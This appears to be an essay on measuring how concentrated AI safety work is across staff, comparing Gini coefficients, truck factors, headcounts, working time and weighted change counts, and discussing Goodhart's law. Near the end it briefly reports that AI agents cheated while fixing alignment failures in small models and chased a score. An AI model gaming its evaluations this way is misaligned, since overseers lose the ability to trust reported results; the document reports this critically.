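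| Unit of contribution | Share of the top 15 |
|---|---|
| Lines of code deleted | 91% |
| Lines of code added | 88% |
| All changes | 83% |
| Changes that fixed a reported problem | 66% |
| Problem reports | 5% |

The last row covers the 15 people who reported the most problems, only three of whom were among the 15 main programmers. A small group built the server, a larger group repaired it, and about 3,060 people reported problems.

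Safety work at an AI company includes all three kinds of task. A few engineers may write the classifiers while hundreds of employees report odd behaviour in the models they use. Counting code changes would then suggest that a tiny group does nearly all the work, while counting reports would suggest that the work is spread across the company.

Mockus and colleagues also had data from commercial telecommunications projects. The top 15 developers made 77% of the changes in a project with 101 developers and 46% in one with 91. Those 15 people were about 15% of each project's developers, compared with 4% at Apache, so the commercial work was spread much more evenly than the percentages suggest. One likely reason is that employees have assigned work and full-time hours, while an open-source volunteer may make only one change. Open-source figures are therefore a poor guide to how concentrated contributions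 are within a company.

*Do Good, Stay Longer?* (Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani, 2026) shows how much those brief visitors affect the Gini. It analysed 3.5 million commits (saved changes to the code) to compare 185 conventional open-source projects with 190 that had a social mission, such as helping health workers track disease.

| Median project | Conventional | Social mission |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of commits | 0.878 | 0.832 |
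| People who made half of all commits | 2 | 3 |
| People who contributed only once | 56.6% | 25.1% |

The conventional projects were more unequal by the Gini, but they also had more than twice the proportion of one-time contributors, who affect the Gini in almost the same way as people who contribute nothing. Treating one-time contributors as zeros and removing them with the rule above would lower the Gini to roughly 0.72 for the conventional projects and 0.78 for the others, which reverses the order. This correction is rough because the medians may come from different projects. The second row is better evidence that the conventional projects depended on fewer people, since one-time contributors hardly affect it. Ouf and colleagues call that measure the "bus factor", but it only counts commits and doesn't measure who knows which file.

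### What public records show about AI safety

AI companies could apply any of these methods to their own records, but they have mostly released totals or figures for a typical employee. For example, Anthropic has reported how much code its typical engineer merges, but that does not show how much engineers differ or which changes were for safety. The telecommunications projects took place inside companies, but they are more than 25 years old and did not involve AI.

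Contribution statements are one public source for measuring how concentrated contributions are. On the web page for *Claude's constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic calls Amanda Askell the primary author and says she wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections and had a core role in revising the document. Three others made significant contributions, and many more people and several Claude models helped. The PDF marks both Askell and Carlsmith as lead authors. In Mint, Olson mentions one main author, which fits the web page better than the PDF.

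The web page's statement implies that the effective number of authors is below 4, because a person who wrote more than half of the text has a squared share above 0.25. If Askell wrote 55%, Carlsmith 30% and the other three 5% each, the effective number would be 2.5. These numbers describe only the writing. Training Claude to follow the document probably took many more people.

Contribution statements in technical papers often cover more people in less detail. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), from the research institute Shanghai AI Lab, describes a model trained to become safer and more capable at the same time. The paper lists 17 people in leading roles and 41 "core contributors", followed by others who took part in some of the work. It defines each role and lists the names within it alphabetically, but does not give anyone's tasks or amount of work.

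Calculating concentration from such a list requires inventing weights. If the 17 leaders and 41 core contributors all count equally, the effective number is 58. If a leader counts five times as much as a core contributor, it is 34. No evidence supports either weighting. Four project managers appear in the paper's acknowledgements for playing a "vital role" in driving the project forward, but not in the list of contributors.

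System cards can be even less informative. In Shanghai AI Lab's citation of OpenAI's o1 system card, the author list begins with Aaron Jaech, Adam Kalai and Adam Lerer, in alphabetical order by first name. Readers can't tell from this order who ran the most evaluations or whether a given author ran any.

Author lists are more useful across many papers. For *What holds AI safety together?*, two social science students mapped the network of co-authors on 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which had 1,815 authors in total. A small group of researchers, many of whom had moved between universities and companies, held the network together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions, but their researchers wrote less with outsiders.

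The students measured how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. This reflects a person's position in the network rather than how much work they did, so someone with three papers that connect two groups can score higher than a colleague with ten papers inside one company. The students also chose the papers by hand to represent the work practitioners consider most important. A reader pointed out that the MATS fellowship alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Choosing well-known papers tends to favour well-known people, which would make the field look more dependent on a few of them.

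Public code for safety evaluations has a more detailed record because its commit history shows who changed which lines and when, so the truck factor algorithm can run on it directly. The main danger is that a company may develop an evaluation privately for a year and then publish the finished code all at once, which makes whoever uploads it appear to have written everything. Avelino and colleagues met a similar problem with projects that had moved to GitHub from another system, and excluded any project in which fewer than 20 commits had added more than half of the files. Studies of public safety code should do the same, although this might exclude much of what companies publish.

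### Errors in crediting contributions

Even a complete code history, like an activity log, leaves out a lot of work. A senior researcher may read a colleague's plan for an evaluation, notice that the model could cheat on it, and save the team a month. The only record of that help might be a one-line comment, or there might be none. One developer told Avelino and colleagues that no automatic system could measure the loss of a project's memory unless all of the project's communication was public.

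Reviews leave records that can be counted. *Beyond Code Contributions* (Karim, Lu and Goggins, 2026) scored the influence of more than 100,000 contributors to cloud software, based on links between people who had worked on the same projects. The top 1% held about 40% of the influence. Influence correlated slightly more strongly with writing review comments (0.68) than with commits (0.64). But anyone who contributes to a large project is linked to everyone else on it, so a high score may partly reflect choosing large projects.

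Some researchers combine several activities into one score. Ouf and colleagues gave commits a weight of 0.25 and comments 0.15 in part of their study. *Same Project, Different Start* (2026) gave commits 0.35 and left comments out. Someone who mostly advises others would rank higher under the first formula. A safety team that mostly reviews other people's work has particular reason to be wary of a measure that rewards writing code.

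Large contributions can also be trivial. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student software projects with a target of 100,000 lines of code. In one of the three that reached it, a script had produced 920 files from a few templates, adding 57,040 lines (29% of the project's total) that the finished game never used. Students in other projects had asked AI agents to write code "in more lines". Counting changes instead of lines would help a little, but an engineer could split one change into ten. If a company used such counts in performance reviews, it should expect engineers to pad their code and split their changes.

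Some people use more than one account, or share one with others. If the most active person in the ten-person example made 20 contributions from each of two accounts, the effective number would rise from 4.4 to 6.8. If the six least active people shared one account, it would fall to 3.8. Ouf and colleagues compared three ways of merging duplicate identities and found that each reduced the number of identities by 9 to 11%. They also excluded automated accounts, partly by searching names and emails for the word "bot".

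Excluding bots used to be a minor data-cleaning step, but AI agents now write much of the code. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude's share is higher. Suppose AI agents make 300 safety changes alongside the 100 that the ten people made themselves.

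| Who gets credit for the agents' 300 changes | Effective number of contributors |
|---|---|
| One account for all the agents | 1.7 |
| Nobody (excluded as a bot) | 4.4 |
| The ten people equally, for launching the agents | 9.3 |

All three rows describe the same work. The first row fairly describes who wrote the code, but it doesn't show how many people chose the problems and checked the results. The last row could be fair if all ten people supervised the agents carefully, but badly misleading if some of them only started the agents.

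AI-written code is a particular problem for the truck factor, which is based on the assumption that people understand the code they wrote. Cury and Avelino tested how sensitive the measure is to that assumption. In files whose developers had linked to a ChatGPT conversation, an average of 39% of the AI's code exactly matched lines in the file. They then simulated removing developers' credit for 39% of the lines they had added to some of their files in 24 popular projects. The simulation had five versions, which affected between 10% and 50% of each developer's files.

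Of the resulting 120 truck factors, 86 fell, typically by two people, one rose and 33 stayed the same. For example, the truck factor of Microsoft's code editor fell from 18 to 16 when the simulation affected half of the files. The simulation assumed that people learn less from copied code than from code they write themselves, and that AI wrote a much smaller share of the code than it does now.

In *The Substrate Collapse*, Wheeler (2026) argues that no such adjustment can make the truck factor reliable. When a person merges code that an agent wrote, the record is the same whether they studied every line or none, so reducing everyone's credit by 39% does not separate the two cases. Wheeler concludes that companies should test understanding directly, for instance by asking engineers to predict how a system will behave or to find where a change belongs.

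This goes a little too far, since an engineer who has directed an agent's work on a safeguard for six months very likely knows more about it than one who has never opened it. Wheeler relies on argument and existing studies and does not newly measure the link between authorship and understanding. But the practical advice is sound. A company that wants to know who could repair its misuse classifier at night would learn more from a drill than from the commit history. Agents make this more urgent because, as *Agentic process evidence* notes, no colleague is left to question about the change when an agent's session ends.

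Measured concentration also depends on the length of the period. *Bursts and Triggers* (2025) found that developers in 51 open-source projects worked in bursts and that the top 10% made 77% of commits on average. Suppose four engineers take turns leading a safety project, one per quarter. Each quarter, the leader makes 70 changes and the others make 10 each, which gives a Gini of 0.45 and an effective number of 1.9. Over the whole year, each engineer makes 100 changes, so the Gini is 0 and the effective number is 4.

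Measured concentration can also depend on the time of year. In *An Empirical Analysis of Community and Coding Patterns* (2026), core contributors' share of commits sometimes fell below 60% in conventional open-source projects, but often stayed above 80% all year in projects with a social mission. The start of a project is unusual because its founders do most of the work, so *Same Project, Different Start* leaves out the first 12 months.

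A very long period has the opposite fault of crediting people who have moved on. When Avelino and colleagues asked whether they had named the right main developers, one respondent answered "historically yes, currently no". If a safety team has just lost two senior engineers, a five-year total could look reassuring even though nobody still at the company understands the code. Calculating the measures for the last quarter, the last year and the whole history, and checking which of the top contributors still work there, would reveal the problem.

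## Why different counts of the same company disagree

In most of the earlier examples, the invented company's safety team did only safety work. A second invented company, also with 1,000 full-time employees, is more realistic. Its safety team has 50 members, who spend 70% of their time on safety work. Outside the team, 150 engineers spend 20% of their time on it, and the remaining 800 employees spend none.

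The company's safety share depends on what is in the numerator:

- Members of the safety team: 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%
- Everyone who does any safety work: 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%
- Working time: (50 × 0.7 + 150 × 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = 65 FTE ÷ 1,000 = 6.5%

The team supplies 35 of the 65 FTE spent on safety, and the other engineers supply the remaining 30, or 46%.

Counting outputs gives different answers again, depending on how they are weighted. Over a year, the company recorded 200 safety changes, such as new evaluations and repaired classifiers, of which the safety team made 80 and other engineers made 120. The head of the safety team might object that the team's changes are bigger. If each of them counts three times as much as a change by anyone else, the team has 240 points and the other engineers have 120.

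| Measure | Share from outside the safety team |
|---|---|
| Team headcount | 0% |
| Everyone who does any safety work | 75% |
| Working time | 46% |
| Safety changes | 60% |
| Safety changes, with the team's counted three times | 33% |

The 33% and 75% figures are both arithmetically correct. Someone could quote the 33% to argue for a bigger safety team, or the 75% to argue that the company doesn't need one.

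### What each count leaves out

One person's contribution to safety is the product of three terms:

Contribution = hours worked × share of time spent on safety × useful output per safety hour

In a working year of 1,800 hours, a member of the safety team does 1,260 hours of safety work and one of the 150 engineers does 360. Team headcount uses none of the three terms and counts each team member as one and everyone else as zero. A count of everyone who takes part includes anyone whose second term is above zero. An FTE figure is the product of the first two terms and leaves out the third.

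A count of changes partly reflects all three terms, because people who work longer, spend more of their time on safety or work faster usually make more changes. But a corrected typo in an evaluation counts as much as a new classifier, and someone who only advises others has a count of zero.

At the imaginary company, the team needed about 790 safety hours for each change and the engineers needed 450. The engineers were therefore 1.75 times as productive per hour, if all changes are equally useful. They may know their own systems better, or they may have picked the small jobs. The change count fits either explanation. What settles the matter is *w*, the value of an average team change compared with an average outside change:

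Outside share = 120 ÷ (120 + 80 × *w*)

When *w* is 1.75, an hour of safety work is equally useful in both groups, and the outside share is 46%, the same as by working time. When *w* is 1.5, each group has done half the work. Who does most of the company's safety work therefore depends on whether *w* is above or below 1.5. So far, the only source for the figure of three is the head of the safety team.

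### When team headcount is too low or too high

Team headcount treats team members as if they spent all of their time on safety, which makes the figure too high, and everyone else as if they spent none, which makes it too low. Compared with working time, it understates safety work when:

Outside contributors × their share of time on safety > team size × the team's share of time on other work

The left side is 150 × 0.2 = 30 and the right side is 50 × 0.3 = 15, so the headcount of 50 is 15 below the true figure of 65 FTE. The headcount will usually be too low at a company with many part-time contributors. If the engineers spent only 10% of their time on safety, both sides would be 15 and the headcount would happen to be correct.

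Headcount can also be too high. In a year with many launches, the safety team might spend so much time on product support, such as answering questions from customers and sales staff, that only 40% of its time goes to safety. The engineers might also cut their share to 10% to work on the launches. Safety work would then fall by nearly half, to 20 + 15 = 35 FTE, but the team would still have 50 members. A count of everyone who does any safety work would also stay the same, at 200. That count overstates the time spent on safety unless everyone in it works on safety full time.

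Small errors in estimating how much time people outside the safety team spend on safety change the count a lot, because there are so many of these people. If the 150 engineers spend 15% of their time on safety instead of 20%, the share of safety time from outside the team is 39%. If they spend 25%, it is 52%. If each of the 800 employees counted as doing no safety work spent half an hour of a 40-hour week on it, they would add 10 FTE, as much as 14 members of the safety team contribute. Estimates made from outside the company, such as Glass.ai's, also contain classification errors.

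### Relabelling

Now the company moves 100 of the 150 engineers into the safety team. They keep their old tasks and still spend 20% of their time on safety.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Team headcount, share of staff | 5% | 15% |
| Everyone who does any safety work, share of staff | 20% | 20% |
| Working time, share of staff time | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Outside share of safety time | 46% | 15% |
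| Outside share of safety changes | 60% | 20% |

The last row assumes that each of the 150 engineers makes the same number of changes. Only the two measures that ignore team membership stay the same. An outsider who saw the headcount for both years would think the company had tripled its safety effort, even though nobody had spent more time on it.

Weights that depend on the team make this worse. When each change by the team counts three times, the company's total rises from 360 points to 520, because 80 changes by the relabelled engineers are now worth 240 points instead of 80. A change's weight should therefore not depend on which team made it.

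Relabelling also works in reverse, as when OpenAI divided the Preparedness team's subjects among other teams. It can also increase the amount of safety work done, because a head of safety may protect the new members' time better than a product manager did. If the 100 engineers went from spending 20% of their time on safety to 50%, the company's safety work would rise from 65 to 95 FTE.

### Who could set the weights

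The safety team knows its work best but would be grading itself. Product managers know which changes delayed a launch but may not know which prevented harm. Outside experts have less at stake, but their weights are useful only if different experts would give similar ones.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how far experts agree on a related question, which of two proposals for safety research is better. They needed reliable human judgements to test whether AI models could judge such proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored them from 1 to 5.

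Four researchers read each set of three proposals, first alone and then in two pairs. Members of each pair discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Because the two pairs did not confer, Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's. Before any discussion, agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. After discussion, it was 68% for judgements in which a researcher had reported strong confidence, and still close to chance for the rest.

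The final test uses only the clearest cases, which are pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, with that researcher's preference as the expert label for each.

Baig and colleagues estimated how often other experts would agree with these labels. For each proposal in a pair, they randomly picked one score from the researchers who had not discussed that proposal with the labeller, then counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. Excluding ties, this preference matched the label 77% of the time. A stricter comparison used only pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals. It matched the label 83% of the time but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

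The 77% measures agreement and not accuracy, since the researchers judged plans and not results. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two judges each pick it with probability *p*, independently of each other, they agree with probability:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 77% would then mean that each judge is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% would mean about 62%. These estimates are probably too high, because all ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and people who share a mistaken belief will agree without being right.

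A company that weighted its 200 changes could not discard the difficult ones, so its reviewers' agreement rate might be closer to 53% than to 77%. But finished changes provide evidence that proposals don't, such as how many dangerous requests a classifier has blocked, and reviewers with that evidence might agree more often.

The recorded discussions show which disagreements a company could hope to remove. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one did not know about earlier work, both of which can be fixed by talking. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Researchers can't settle whether preventing a rare catastrophe is worth more than preventing a common, smaller harm by reading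 more carefully, so the company's leaders would have to choose, and should publish their choice along with the weights.

Random disagreement matters less for teams than for individuals. If reviewers sometimes score a change too high and sometimes too low, most of the error disappears in an average over 80 changes, but it could badly distort the assessment of an engineer who made two. Bias does not average out, because reviewers who expect more from the safety team will overrate all 80 of its changes. A company should therefore hide the author's name and team where it can. The *TASTE* study can't show how large this bias is, because one AI model wrote all of the proposals.

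The reviewing itself would take little time. In the study, four researchers each spent half an hour on three proposals, and at that pace 200 changes would take about 133 hours of researchers' time in total. A reader of the *TASTE* post doubted that roughly 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion, was enough to form a considered opinion.

### Could an AI model set them?

AI models could spend much longer on each change, but they have done poorly at this kind of judgement. The best model in the August study, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the expert labels, and the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models of the time on general tests of AI agents, so greater overall ability does not guarantee better judgement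 of research. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

The gap between 60% and 77% somewhat exaggerates the models' weakness, because only the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague. One of the *TASTE* researchers agreed in the comments that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of people who had discussed the proposals.

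Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right when they answered the same one. Baig and colleagues found that models focused on how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on the same-question pairs, though there were only 18 of them. A model that weighted a company's safety changes might similarly give an engineer too much credit for doing exactly what an unimportant ticket asked.

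Other tests of judgement suggest the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computer science with the work that human researchers went on to publish. The models were reasonably good at finding the directions researchers chose and much weaker at turning them into concrete approaches. Both results are indirect evidence, because designing research is a different skill from judging it.

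Models do far better when they have a score to aim for, as the agents had when they reduced ten alignment failures in small models. A company could let a model weight the changes whose effects it can measure, such as a change in a classifier's error rate, and have people weight the rest. This risks giving the measurable changes most of the attention.

### When a count becomes a target

A count that describes a company fairly well can become inaccurate once people's pay or reputation depends on it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. People look for the easiest way to raise the number, and for most counts of safety work, the easiest way adds very little safety.

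A company can raise its safety team headcount by relabelling existing teams. It can also raise the number of people who do any safety work by spreading a few tasks widely. If the imaginary company gave its other 800 employees one hour of safety tasks a year, the share of staff who do safety work would rise from 20% to 100%, but the time spent on it would rise by less than half an FTE.

Counting changes can do more damage, because it may alter the work itself. If the company paid a bonus for each safety change, the team would have a reason to give up its large projects and make small fixes like everyone else's. At the engineers' rate of one change per 450 hours, the team would make 140 changes a year instead of 80. If its old changes really were worth three times as much as small ones, the results would be:

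| | Before the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Safety changes | 200 | 260 |
| Value in points | 360 | 260 |

The count rises by 30% while the value of the work falls by 28%. The small fixes are all genuine, so an auditor looking for fraud would find none.

Something similar happened at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, where an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that BP had relied on the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe. BP also used that rate as the safety measure when setting staff bonuses. Personal injuries are mostly things like falls and cuts, and preventing them does little to stop an explosion. The refinery had meanwhile left faulty instruments unrepaired. The low injury rate made it easier to overlook the risk of a rare disaster, though the board also blamed cost-cutting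 and several other failures.

An AI company could repeat this mistake by rewarding staff for the number of toxic answers they prevent, which is easy to count, when the greater danger is a model that helps someone make a weapon. AI agents doing safety research can also chase a score, as some did when they cheated while working on the ten alignment failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, so even improvements made without cheating may not carry over to real use.

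A second measure makes some of these tricks visible. If team headcount triples while working time stays at 65 FTE, the company has probably relabelled people. If the number of changes rises by 30%, reviewers can compare a random sample of 20 of the new changes with 20 from the year before, without knowing which year each came from. Keeping both measures out of bonus calculations would help more, though a company that publishes them will still want them to look good.
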